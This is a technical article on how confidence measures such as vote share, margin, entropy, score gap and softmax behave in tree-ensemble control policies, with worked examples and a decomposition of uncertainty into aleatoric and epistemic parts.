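# Confidence measures for tree-ensemble policies, and whether they show when a policy can be trusted

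## How a tree ensemble chooses an action

A tree-ensemble policy is a set of decision trees that together choose an action in every situation a controlled system can reach. The system may be a power grid, where an action reconnects equipment inside a substation to reroute current, or a small robot, which can turn left, turn right or drive forward. The usual alternative is a neural network. In *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal (2024) found that tree ensembles outperformed neural networks on most tasks whose inputs are named quantities, such as the positions of players on a football pitch. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) could usually verify a tree ensemble far faster than the neural network it imitated.

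The trees in an ensemble do not always favour the same action. Practitioners often measure a policy's confidence by how much the trees agree, or by the gap between the actions' scores, and trust the policy more where this measure is high. The meaning of the measure depends on how the trees produce an action and what they store from training.

### From a state to an action

A state describes the whole system at one moment by giving a value for each variable in a fixed list, such as the load on each power line. An action is one item from a finite list, and a policy assigns one action to each state. The action moves the system to a new state, which may depend on outside events. For instance, in a logistics benchmark that Jain and colleagues based on an application at the aircraft maker Airbus, the policy chooses actions without information about which part the factory will request next. A run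 is the sequence of states produced by applying the policy repeatedly from a start state until the run reaches a goal, a failure or a time limit.

A decision tree turns a state into scores through a series of tests, or splits, each of which compares one variable with a fixed threshold and sends the state left or right. The path ends at a leaf, which stores one score for each action. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) gives an example with three trees, three variables and two actions. If the state is v1 = 4, v2 = 7, v3 = 2, then in the first tree the test v1 < 3 fails, v2 < 4 fails and v3 < 3 succeeds. The state therefore reaches a leaf with the scores (6, 1), which are 6 for the first action and 1 for the second.

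Since every split tests a single variable, the states that reach a given leaf fill a rectangular region, the leaf box. A tree's output is constant inside a box and can change abruptly at its edges. The box of the leaf just reached is v1 ≥ 3, v2 ≥ 4, v3 < 3. A state with v1 = 40 and the other two values unchanged is far from the original state but lies in the same box, so it receives the same scores. A state with v3 = 3 lies just outside the box and goes to another leaf, whose scores may be quite different.

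The other two trees apply their own tests to the same state, and the ensemble adds up the results:

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Tree 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Tree 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Sum | 12 | 14 |

The second action has the higher total, so the policy takes it. With the first tree alone, the policy would have taken the other action by a wide margin, so these three leaves support more than one interpretation of how confident the choice is.

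In general, if T₁(s), …, Tₙ(s) are the score vectors that the n trees return for state s, the ensemble computes F(s) = T₁(s) + … + Tₙ(s) and selects the action with the largest entry in F(s). Some actions are impossible in some states. For example, a truck cannot unload a package it does not carry. So Jain and colleagues also study policies with an applicability filter, which takes the highest-scoring action that is possible in that state. If the second action in the example were inapplicable, the filtered policy would take the first, even though it scored 12 points and the second scored 14.

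A state's output configuration is the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. Here, those are the leaves with (6, 1), (5, 8) and (1, 5). Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, note that this list fully determines the ensemble's output. All states that share a configuration lie in the overlap of its leaf boxes, which is also a box. So any confidence measure that uses only the contents of the leaves has the same value everywhere in that box.

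Many combinations of leaves are impossible, because one leaf may require a variable to be below 3 while another requires it to be above 4. But as trees are added, the possible combinations soon outnumber the training examples. Devos and colleagues counted them for a boosted ensemble on a data set of California house prices with eight variables and about 20,600 examples. Six trees of depth five or less had 62,248 possible combinations, seven had 173,826 and eight had 385,214. Most of these cannot have occurred in training, yet the ensemble returns a full set of scores for each.

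Eight trees is a small ensemble. Schubert and Höller's benchmark policies have between 5 and 30 trees. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) trains a forest of 100 trees for power-grid control. Its trees have an average of 954 leaves each, so the forest is too large for a person to read.

### Forests and boosted ensembles

The sum F(s) looks the same whichever method built the trees, but the individual terms do not mean the same thing.

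A random forest grows its trees separately. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) defines the random draws that shape each tree as independent of those for the other trees and identically distributed. In his experiments, Breiman trained each tree on its own sample of the training data, drawn with replacement, which left out about a third of the examples. At each node, the algorithm looked for a split among only a few randomly chosen variables. Each tree in a forest therefore predicts the whole answer by itself. Breiman's forests give each tree one vote, while others average the numbers in the leaves. Averaging selects the same action as summing, because dividing every total by the number of trees does not change their order.

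Boosting, which Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, developed for regression trees, builds the ensemble in sequence. The algorithm starts from an initial guess and measures how the current total errs on the training data. It fits the next tree to the correction that would reduce the error fastest, adds a scaled-down version of that tree to the total, and repeats. After K trees the output is

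F(s) = F₀ + ε·h₁(s) + … + ε·h_K(s),

where F₀ is the initial guess, h₁ to h_K are the trees and ε, the learning rate, sets how much of each correction the algorithm applies. No tree after the first is an attempt at the whole answer.

Disagreement between trees means different things in a forest and in a boosted ensemble. Suppose the right score for some action is 10. Three trees of a forest might return 9, 10 and 11. These are separate estimates of the same quantity, and their spread indicates how much the estimate depends on which examples each tree saw. *AutoTandemML* (2025), a paper on engineering design, uses the standard deviation across a forest's 150 trees as the uncertainty of the prediction. Three boosted trees, with a starting guess of zero and a learning rate of one, might return 7, 2 and 1, which add up to 10. These numbers differ far more, but only because the later trees had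 less error left to correct. A late tree may even score the runner-up above the chosen action only because the earlier trees overshot. Counting boosted trees as votes therefore has no clear interpretation.

The contrast needs two qualifications. A forest's trees are independent in their random draws but not in their errors, because all the resamples come from one data set. In Breiman's analysis, a forest's accuracy depends on how strong the trees are and how strongly they correlate. He also conjectured that AdaBoost, an older boosting method that reweights the training examples after each tree, comes to behave like a random forest in its later stages. That conjecture was only about AdaBoost, and it does not make the corrections in Friedman's method separate estimates.

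### Three ways to obtain the trees

Most policies in the verification literature are trained by **imitation**. An existing controller, the teacher, runs in the environment, and the ensemble learns to reproduce its choices. Jain and colleagues ran neural teachers from 5,000 random start states and recorded the teacher's estimated value for every action in each state. They then fitted forests and boosted ensembles of various sizes to those values, discarded any that reached an unsafe state in 10,000 simulated runs, and kept those that earned the most reward. For the robot benchmark they trained on the teacher's chosen action instead, so the leaves of an imitation-trained ensemble do not always hold value estimates.

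Dmitruka and Freivalds also trained their power-grid policy on chosen actions. They kept only states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit, and for each state they sampled three actions from the teacher's probabilities. The same state could therefore appear in the training data with conflicting labels. When the scores in a leaf containing such states are close together, the cause may be that the teacher gave several actions similar probabilities.

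A forest can also **estimate action values** directly. The value Q(s, a) of an action a in state s is the total future reward to expect from taking a in s and following the policy afterwards, usually with later rewards discounted. The standard method here is fitted Q-iteration, which works from a log of past transitions. *Learning Agent for a Heat-Pump Thermostat With a Set-Back Strategy* (2015) applies it to heating, where the aim is to minimise cost:

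1. Set the estimated value of every state and action to zero.
2. For each logged transition, compute a target: the immediate cost plus the lowest cost that the current estimate assigns to any action in the next state.
3. Fit a new ensemble (of 60 trees, in this case) to all the targets, and return to step 2.

The first round captures only immediate costs, and each further round extends the horizon by one step. *Reinforcement Learning Applied to an Electric Water Heater* (2015) uses the same method and runs it until the estimate covers all the future costs that matter. Both works use extremely randomised trees, a variant of the random forest that also picks split thresholds at random. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation in Intensive Care* (2017) notes that the trees have to be rebuilt in every round, whereas a neural network could update its existing weights.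 After the final round, the policy takes the action with the best estimated value. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Exploration* (2016) adds an algorithm, Fitted Policy Forest, that extracts a separate policy from such a forest. The trees of the final round all learn from targets computed from the previous round's forest, so if those targets are wrong, the trees can agree closely on a wrong value.

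The remaining method is to **boost on reward**, without a teacher or a fixed log. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Methods*, Brown and Petrik (2018) treat the summed scores as preferences and convert them into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives action i the probability exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ), where xᵢ is the preference for action i. The policy draws its actions from these probabilities for a batch of runs. The algorithm then calculates the reward that followed each action, subtracts the reward expected from that state, trains a new tree on the result and adds it to the ensemble. On the cart-pole task, in which a cart must keep a pole upright for 200 steps, the ensemble needed 8,000 to 10,000 runs to come close to the maximum, compared with about 400 for a neural network.

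Fuhrer and colleagues made the approach practical for larger tasks. Each of their trees fits the gradient of expected reward. This gradient depends on an action's advantage, which is the action's value minus the average value of following the current policy in that state. Each leaf stores the policy's parameters and an estimate of the state's value. Their ensembles did best in grid worlds built from distinct objects, and did worse than neural networks on most Atari games when the input was the console's raw memory.

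A leaf may therefore hold a class score, an action value or a preference, none of which is a probability that the action is safe. A confidence measure computed from the leaves means something different in each case. If the totals of 12 and 14 from the earlier example are class scores, the second action's lead is evidence about what the teacher would do. If they are action values from a boosted ensemble, the lead is a prediction that the second action will earn two more units of reward. If they are preferences, only the difference between them matters, because adding the same constant to both leaves the softmax unchanged. The size of that difference reflects how far training has pushed the policy towards one action.

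### Matching, choosing well and staying safe

People who call a policy trustworthy may mean that its actions match the teacher's, that it chooses the available action with the highest expected reward, or that the whole run stays safe. Fidelity, the share of states in which student and teacher choose the same action, measures only the match with the teacher. Average reward over many runs is indirect evidence about the quality of the choices. Safety, as Jain and colleagues define it, is stricter than either, because a policy is unsafe if even one possible run from a permitted start state reaches an unsafe state before it reaches a goal.

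A forest trained to imitate a teacher policy can often choose different actions from the teacher and still perform better. In Dmitruka and Freivalds's power-grid study, the forest chose the teacher's most probable action in 63.3% of test states. Yet over 100 simulated episodes, it earned a mean reward of 5,581, compared with the teacher's 4,530, and kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 episodes, compared with the teacher's 37. A single decision tree trained on the same data matched the teacher in 78.3% of states but performed almost identically to the forest. Part of the gain may be because the tree and the forest always took their top action, while the half-trained teacher still chose partly at random. The grid was also small, with only 14 substations. Still, a confidence measure that perfectly predicted agreement with this teacher would have been a poor guide to which actions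 were good.

High reward does not show that a policy is safe, either. In one episode of the same study, the single tree lasted the full three weeks but briefly pushed a line to more than 120% of its limit. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) tested this more systematically for single-tree policies on cart-pole, where the reward fully covers the safety condition. It could not verify any of the policies with near-maximal average reward as safe for 200 steps, and for one of them the proof reached only 27 steps. The method overestimates the set of states a policy can reach, so a failed proof does not show that the pole would fall.

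A tree ensemble can be safer when it copies its teacher less faithfully. One of the neural teachers that Jain and colleagues used would drive their robot into a wall. The forest and the boosted ensemble trained to imitate it turned the robot aside at the last step, and both were proved safe. Jain and colleagues attribute this to coincidence, because nothing in the training would have made the trees depart from their teacher.

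## Confidence computed from votes and scores

A confidence measure turns the leaves that a state reaches, or their totals, into one number for the chosen action. In the three-tree example above, the leaves (6, 1), (5, 8) and (1, 5) add up to 12 and 14, so the policy takes the second action. Confidence in that choice is 0.67 if measured by the share of trees that vote for it, 0.54 by the winning total divided by the sum of both totals, and 0.88 by the softmax of the totals. Each measure leaves out different information, and its result can be read as a probability only after certain kinds of training.

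### Counting trees and averaging leaves

The vote share is the fraction of trees whose own first choice is the action the ensemble takes. If a* is that action and M is the number of trees,

vote share = (number of trees that score a* highest) / M.

In the example, two of the three trees, 2 and 3, score the second action highest, so its vote share is 2/3. The strength of each tree's preference doesn't affect the vote share, so tree 2's narrow preference of 8 to 5 counts as much as tree 3's 5 to 1. The split of the remaining votes doesn't affect it either. An action with 40% of the votes may have one rival with 39% or six rivals with 10% each.

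The averaged leaf probability keeps the strength of each tree's preference. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, describe how a forest typically obtains it. Each leaf records how often each class occurred in its box during training. The forest converts these counts to proportions and averages them over the trees:

p(a) = (1/M) · (p₁(a) + … + p_M(a)).

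If the leaf values in the example are counts, the proportions for the second action are 1/7, 8/13 and 5/6, and their average is 0.53. The normalised score, 14/26 = 0.54, differs slightly because it pools the examples from all three leaves. Tree 2's leaf holds 13 examples, so it has more influence on the pooled score than on the average, which weights every tree equally.

Software differs in which of these it computes. According to *Ensembles*, a chapter in the manual of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, the library's forests average the trees' probabilities, whereas Breiman's original forests give each tree one vote. The two methods can give different results. In a worked example in the manual, three classifiers assign the probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) to three classes. Two of the three classifiers prefer the second class, so its vote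 share is 0.67, but its average probability is only 0.40.

Voting and averaging can select different actions. Suppose a forest of three trees chooses between two actions. Two trees give the first action a probability of 0.55, and the third gives it 0.05. The first action wins the vote two to one, but its average probability is only 0.38, so a forest that averages chooses the second. The vote share of the chosen action is then 1/3, even though the forest has worked as designed.

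For a forest trained on a teacher's actions, the averaged leaf probability estimates how often the teacher takes the action in states like the current one. Checking the accuracy of this estimate requires held-out data. For a forest trained on action values, the vote share is still meaningful as the fraction of trees whose estimates rank the action highest, but the normalised score is not, because action values can be negative. Schubert and Höller give an example in which the leaves evaluated so far add up to 10 for one action and −3 for the other, so dividing 10 by the sum of 7 would give a "probability" of 1.43.

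### Margin and entropy

Two further measures start from a full set of probabilities p(a), one for each action. The margin is the highest probability minus the second highest. The entropy is

H = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a),

where the sum runs over the actions. It is zero when one action has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions, when all actions are equally probable. High entropy therefore means low confidence.

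Both formulas can be applied to probabilities from different sources, so a reported margin or entropy means little unless its author names the source. In the example, the votes give a margin of 0.33 and an entropy of 0.92 bits. The normalised scores give a margin of 0.08 and an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. The softmax probabilities give a margin of 0.76 and an entropy of 0.53 bits.

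With only two actions, margin and entropy rank decisions by confidence in the same order, so either can be used. The margin equals 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the leading action, and the entropy falls as p rises above one half. Any threshold on one measure therefore corresponds to a threshold on the other.

With three actions, the margin and the entropy can rank states in opposite orders. Suppose a robot's policy gives 0.5 to turning left, 0.5 to turning right and nothing to driving forward. The margin is zero and the entropy is 1 bit. In another state, the policy gives 0.7 to driving forward and 0.15 to each turn. The margin rises to 0.55, but the entropy also rises, to 1.18 bits, because every action has some probability. The policy is therefore far more confident in the second state when measured by the margin, but less confident when measured by the entropy. The margin is the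 better measure of how close the decision was. The entropy also depends on how probability is spread among actions that were unlikely to be selected. Unless it is split into two parts, it cannot distinguish trees that each spread their probability across several actions from trees that favor different actions.

### Score gap and softmax

The score gap is the combined score of the chosen action minus that of the runner-up, here 14 − 12 = 2. It is computed without probabilities.

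Whatever the scores mean, the gap shows how far they would have to change before the policy switched to another action. Schubert and Höller use this in their verification method. In their example, two trees remain to be evaluated and the leading action is ahead by 10 − (−3) = 13. The other action can gain at most 7 on it in one tree and 5 in the other. Since the total of 12 is less than 13, the leading action wins in every state under consideration, and the algorithm can stop without looking at the remaining leaves. This proves only which action the policy takes.

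A gap between action values has a further meaning. The difference

Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂)

is the reward that the policy would expect to lose by taking the runner-up a₂ once instead of its preferred action a₁. The example's gap of 2 is a predicted loss of two units in a boosted ensemble, but only 2/3 of a unit in a forest, where the prediction is the average over the trees.

An expected loss does not give the probability that the chosen action is the better one, because that probability also depends on how accurate the estimates are. Suppose the error in an estimated gap of 2 follows a normal distribution around zero, and nothing else is known about the two actions. The chosen action then has about a 98% chance of being the better one if the standard deviation of the error is 1, and about a 58% chance if it is 10.

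A small gap can occur whether the available actions are good or bad. If a robot facing a wall can turn left or right equally well, the gap between the two turns is close to zero, although both are good choices. The gap is also close to zero in a state where every action ends in a crash. A rule that hands over control whenever the gap is small would treat these two states alike.

The softmax function turns scores into numbers that look like probabilities. With two actions, it depends on the gap g alone:

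softmax confidence = exp(14) / (exp(12) + exp(14)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)) = 0.88.

If someone doubles every value in every leaf, the totals become 24 and 28. The policy takes the same action in this state and in every other state, since doubling does not change the order of the totals. But the gap is now 4, and the softmax confidence rises to 0.98. Adding the same constant to every leaf value also leaves every action unchanged, and this time the normalised score moves instead:

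| Measure | Original | All leaf values doubled | 10 added to every leaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Averaged leaf proportion | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Normalised score | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Score gap | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

For action values, softmax confidence is arbitrary because it depends on the units. If the leaves hold expected savings in euros, converting them to cents turns the gap of 2 into 200 and raises the confidence to almost exactly 1, although neither the policy nor the evidence for it has changed. The same problem applies to most of the policies that Jain and colleagues trained. Those policies learned their teachers' action values by regression, so a softmax of their scores would depend on the units of the teachers' reward function.

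Two kinds of training do fix the scale. The first is boosting on a teacher's actions with the log-loss, which penalises the ensemble according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe this for the boosting library CatBoost, where the trees return values on a logarithmic scale and the softmax converts their sums to probabilities. A confidence of 0.88 is then the model's estimate of the probability that the teacher would take the action. This estimate can still be too high, because on training data that the trees can separate perfectly, every further round reduces the log-loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. A longer training run therefore produces higher confidence even if the policy's choices no longer change.

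The other is boosting on reward as Brown and Petrik do it, where the policy draws its actions from the softmax probabilities. A value of 0.88 then means the policy takes this action in 88% of its visits to the state. The value describes the policy's behaviour exactly, but it does not estimate whether the action is good.

### Removing impossible actions

*Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues) applies the applicability filter to all its policies. The filter changes every confidence measure, and for some measures the result depends on whether the filter is applied before or after the calculation.

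Suppose the three leaves in the example also hold scores for a third action: 7 in tree 1, 2 in tree 2 and 9 in tree 3. Its total of 18 is higher than the other two actions' totals of 12 and 14. It has two of the three votes, a score gap of 4 and a softmax confidence of 0.98. Now suppose the third action is impossible in this state, so the policy takes the second action instead.

The gap between the two best remaining totals is 2. The softmax confidence is 0.88, whether one removes the third action first or computes all three probabilities and rescales the remaining two. The entropy of the softmax probabilities rises from 0.15 to 0.53 bits because the filter removed a clear winner and left two actions with closer totals.

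The vote share has three possible values, depending on how one treats votes for the impossible action. Trees 1 and 3 voted for that action, so if all votes count, only one tree in three voted for the action the policy takes, and the share is 0.33. If one discards the two impossible votes, only one vote remains and the share is 1. If each tree votes again among the possible actions, the second action wins two votes to one and the share is 0.67. The last version is the most sensible because every tree takes part in the decision the policy faces. But it requires the scores in the leaves, so a program that records only each tree's first choice cannot compute it.

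The filter's implementation can also affect the result. For their verifier, Jain and colleagues keep impossible actions in the ensemble and add trees that penalise each one by at least the difference between the highest and lowest totals the ensemble could produce. With a penalty of 30, the totals in the example would be 12, 14 and −12. The ensemble still selects the right action and the softmax confidence is still 0.88, but the normalised score becomes 14/14 = 1. Removing the penalised actions before computing confidence avoids this problem.

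In the extreme case, when only one action is possible, its softmax confidence is 1, the entropy is 0 and there is no gap to compute because there is no runner-up. In a log of a policy's decisions, these states look like its most confident ones, although the ensemble had no influence on the action. An evaluation that includes them will overstate how often high confidence reflects what the trees have learned.

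### Noise from the number of trees

A vote share from a small forest is a noisy measurement. Given the training data, the algorithm draws each tree independently, so every tree has the same probability q of voting for a given action in a given state. This q is the vote share that an infinitely large forest would have. A forest of M trees estimates it in the way that a poll of M people estimates support for a candidate. If the observed share is p, its standard error is

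√(p(1 − p) / M).

For p = 0.6 and M = 20, the standard error is 0.11, so a second forest of 20 trees, grown from the same data with different random draws, could easily have a vote share of 0.5 or 0.7 in the same state. With 100 trees, as in Dmitruka and Freivalds's power-grid forest, the standard error falls to 0.05.

Policies built for verification are often much smaller, because verifying a forest means considering how the leaves of all its trees combine. Of the 15 random forests in the benchmark set that Schubert and Höller use, 8 have only five trees. Their vote shares can only be multiples of 0.2, and at p = 0.6 the standard error is 0.22. If q is 0.6 and there are two actions, the random draws made in training would alone cause a five-tree forest that chose by majority to take the other action almost a third of the time.

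The formula fails when all the trees agree, because it gives a standard error of zero even though q could be well below 1. If q were 0.86, all the trees in a 20-tree forest would still vote the same way in about one forest out of 20. For averaged leaf probabilities, the formula overestimates the standard error, because the probabilities from individual trees usually vary less than votes of 0 or 1 with the same average.

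Adding trees reduces only the noise that comes from using a finite number of them. The standard error describes how far a forest's output is from that of an infinitely large forest grown from the same data, which may itself be wrong. If the training data contain no states like the current one, the standard error with a thousand trees will be very small even though the forest has no relevant data behind its output.

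None of this applies to boosted trees. Cascioli and colleagues train their policies with XGBoost, another boosting library, and use 20 trees for each. A standard error of 0.11 for the share of these trees that favour the chosen action would be invalid, because the formula assumes that each tree is an independent draw from the same distribution, whereas each boosted tree corrects the ones before it. If three corrections change the gap between two actions by +3, −0.6 and −0.4, the chosen action is ahead by 2 with a vote share of only 1/3. More trees would not make the vote share more precise, because they would correct whatever error was left.

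Training a boosted ensemble several times can show how uncertain its predictions are, but only if the training involves some randomness. Otherwise, every repetition produces the same ensemble. One way to add randomness is to train each tree on a random half of the data, an option that scikit-learn's documentation recommends combining with a low learning rate. *Tree Ensembles for Contextual Bandits* (2024) instead proposes a dedicated method for estimating the uncertainty of an ensemble's predictions. In a contextual bandit, an agent picks one action for each situation and observes only the reward of that action, so it needs to know which of its estimates are unreliable.

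### Depth and leaf size

Confidence also depends on how far the trees grow. The training algorithm chooses splits that make the leaves purer, so the examples in each leaf increasingly share one label. Following an analysis by Zadrozny and Elkan, *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) attributes to this process both a bias in the leaves' label proportions towards 0 and 1 and the instability of those proportions, since each leaf contains few examples.

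If nothing limits a tree's growth, it keeps splitting until each leaf gives 100% to one class. Mueller (2017) explained this in *Random forest prediction probability value is limited to a single decimal point* to a scikit-learn user who was puzzled by coarse probabilities. The average of ten such trees can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. This average is identical to the vote share and carries no information about mixed evidence inside a leaf. The exception is training data with conflicting labels for the same state, such as Dmitruka and Freivalds's. No split can separate identical states, so even a fully grown tree will have some mixed leaves, unless its random sample of the data contains only one of the conflicting labels.

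Fully grown trees also inflate the vote share in states from the training data. A random sample drawn with replacement, as large as the training set, contains any given example with a probability of about 63%. If a state occurs only once in the data, every fully grown tree whose sample contains it reproduces its recorded label. If that label was chosen at random between two equally good actions, and the other 37% of the trees split evenly, the expected vote share for the recorded label is 0.63 + 0.37/2 = 0.82. A developer who checks confidence on the training states will therefore see more agreement than the forest shows in new states. Counting only the trees whose samples don't include the state avoids this problem.

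Limiting the depth has the opposite effect. A tree of depth 5, the limit Cascioli and colleagues used, has at most 32 leaves. At depth 15, the largest limit Jain and colleagues tried, it can have 32,768. With 10,000 training states, the shallower tree's leaves hold more than 300 states on average, while the deeper tree could give every state its own leaf. Large leaves yield stable, moderate proportions, but they may combine states that call for different actions. A score of 0.7 from such a leaf may mean that the teacher was uncertain in all of these states, or that it was certain of one action in 70% of them and of another in the rest.

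Other remedies leave the trees deep and correct the proportions. The Laplace correction adds one imaginary example of each action to every leaf, so a leaf with n examples, k of which carry a given label, returns (k + 1)/(n + A) for that label, where A is the number of actions. With two actions, a pure leaf with a single example returns 0.67 instead of 1, and a pure leaf with 50 examples returns 0.98. The scores therefore reflect the amount of evidence in each leaf, which plain proportions ignore. However, the correction does not reliably help a forest. *Random Forest Calibration* cites work by Boström in which this correction and a related one could reduce a forest's accuracy and worsen its probability estimates. This is probably because averaging over many trees already pulls the scores away from 0 and 1, so smoothing every leaf as well can pull them too far.

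The strength of that pull depends on how much the trees differ. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) points out that considering more variables at each split makes the trees more alike, because they more often split on the same one. The forest's predictions then move closer to 0 or 1. As good defaults, scikit-learn suggests considering every variable at each split for regression, but only a random subset for classification. With these settings, a regression forest fitted to a teacher's action values would have more similar trees than a classification forest fitted to the teacher's chosen actions. A higher vote share in the regression forest could therefore come from the settings rather than from better evidence.

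Ordinary data make it hard to tell which tree depth gives the right confidence, because they contain the teacher's choices but not the probabilities behind them. *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) therefore uses simulated data, where the true probabilities are known, and compares those probabilities with the scores of 250-tree forests whose trees have few or many leaves. The sampling noise of a vote share in such a forest is at most about 0.03, so larger differences from the true probabilities must have other causes.

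Deeper trees can also make decisions more fragile, even as their leaves become purer. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained ensembles to predict collisions between two vehicles, then checked for each test case whether any change of up to 5% in the inputs could produce a wrong answer. For forests of 20 trees, raising the depth from 5 to 15 increased accuracy from 85.8% to 93.0%, but reduced the share of test cases that withstood every such change from 65.6% to 34.1%. In their other task, recognizing handwritten digits, they allowed small changes in brightness within a window of 5 by 5 pixels, and raising the depth of a 25-tree forest from 5 to 10 instead increased the share from 43.0% to 74.8%.

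## Separating conflicting evidence from missing evidence

When a forest's votes split evenly between two actions, the training data may contain many examples of both actions in similar states, or so few examples that the random draws used to build each tree determined its vote. The vote share, margin and entropy can be the same in both cases, but more data would break the tie only in the second case.

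When the same state appears in the data with different actions or outcomes, the conflict produces aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even with unlimited data. Dmitruka and Freivalds sampled the actions in their power-grid data from the teacher's probabilities, so a million more samples would still leave several actions with similar scores. Missing examples produce epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. If the training runs never had two power lines out of service at once, a forest's predictions for every such state have epistemic uncertainty.

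High aleatoric uncertainty can be harmless, for example when a teacher alternates between two equally good turns. High epistemic uncertainty means that the data contain little evidence about the action, which may be good or bad.

The distinction between conflicting and missing evidence depends on what the policy can observe. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible given the current features. In the Airbus logistics benchmark, the next part request is random given what the policy observes, but it would be less random if the policy's inputs included the factory's production schedule.

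The line between conflicting and missing evidence also depends on the trees. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2020) divides epistemic uncertainty into two kinds. Approximation uncertainty is about whether there is enough data to find the best rule the trees can express, and model uncertainty is about whether that rule is the right one. If every tree is too shallow to express the teacher's rule, the trees may all agree on the same wrong approximation, and deeper trees would help but more data would not.

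### Splitting the entropy

Shaker and Hüllermeier take a method developed for neural networks and use it to split a forest's entropy into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Suppose tree m gives action a the probability pₘ(a), and p̄(a) is the average of these probabilities over M trees. The entropy of the average is

H(p̄) = −Σₐ p̄(a) · log₂ p̄(a).

Writing out the first p̄(a) as an average over the trees gives

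H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₐ pₘ(a) · log₂ p̄(a).

The mean entropy of the individual trees has the same form, except that each tree's own probability stands inside the logarithm:

mean H(pₘ) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₐ pₘ(a) · log₂ pₘ(a).

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

I = (1/M) Σₘ Σₐ pₘ(a) · log₂ [pₘ(a) / p̄(a)].

This remainder is the mutual information between the action and the choice of tree. It measures how much the uncertainty about the action would fall, on average, if one knew which tree to believe. Each tree contributes zero if its probabilities equal the average and a positive amount otherwise. The total therefore splits into two parts:

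H(p̄) = mean H(pₘ) + I,

where the mean entropy is the aleatoric part and the mutual information is the epistemic part.

These labels come from treating each tree as a hypothesis about how states relate to actions. Under any single hypothesis, the only uncertainty left is the randomness it predicts. If several hypotheses fit the data but make different predictions, there is not enough data to determine which is right. In Bayesian theory, the hypotheses are draws from a probability distribution over all possible rules, given the data, and a forest's trees are a convenient substitute for those draws.

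In the three-tree example, the leaves hold the counts (6, 1), (5, 8) and (1, 5). The entropy of the trees' average prediction is 0.997 bits, and the mean entropy of the individual trees is 0.734 bits. The difference, 0.263 bits, is the epistemic uncertainty. About a quarter of the total uncertainty therefore comes from disagreement between the trees, and the rest comes from mixed leaves.

Three forests of ten trees show the split at its extremes:

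| What the ten trees predict | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give each action 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Five are sure of one action, five of the other | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| All are sure of the same action, in a region without data | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average probability is 0.5 in both of the first two rows, so plain entropy cannot distinguish them, but the split can. The last row shows the method's central weakness. Data is as scarce as it can be, yet the measured epistemic uncertainty is zero because mutual information measures only disagreement between trees.

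The split can also misclassify uncertainty. Fully grown trees usually end in leaves with a single label, so every tree has zero entropy and all of the forest's uncertainty counts as epistemic. Suppose the teacher chooses at random between two equally good turns, and each training state occurs once. Fully grown trees will learn the random labels and disagree in new states, as in the second row of the table, even though the teacher's randomness caused the disagreement. Limiting the depth would merge these states into larger leaves with mixed labels, and the same uncertainty would count as aleatoric. Shaker and Hüllermeier note that a forest's settings influence the estimates and call for a thorough study of the relationship.

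For a forest of action values, the leaves hold no probabilities, so the entropy formula does not apply. Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020), in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, give the corresponding split for numerical predictions:

total variance = variance of the predicted means + mean of the predicted variances.

If three trees predict values of 9, 10 and 11 for an action, and the targets in each leaf have a variance of 4, the epistemic part is 0.67 and the aleatoric part is 4. A policy that maximises expected reward has to pick the action with the highest mean, so only the epistemic part is directly relevant to whether it has picked correctly. The aleatoric part shows how widely the outcome may vary even when the choice is correct. Both numbers depend on the units of reward, whereas the entropy split is measured in bits.

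### Why distant states look certain

Trees can agree in a region without data because their outermost leaf boxes extend without limit. The training algorithm places each threshold within the range of values in the training data, so no threshold divides the space beyond that range.

Suppose a robot's training data contain speeds of up to 1 metre per second, and near that speed the teacher always drove straight ahead. At 5 metres per second, or any higher speed, the robot's state reaches the same leaves as at 1 metre per second if the other variables are unchanged, so no measure computed from the leaves changes. The vote share is still 1, and both parts of the entropy are still zero.

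Malinin and colleagues observed this behaviour in a classification problem with three classes arranged in spirals. Outside the training data, the models repeated their predictions from the nearest edge. Their uncertainty was therefore high beyond edges where the classes met and low beyond edges where one class dominated, and it did not increase with distance from the data.

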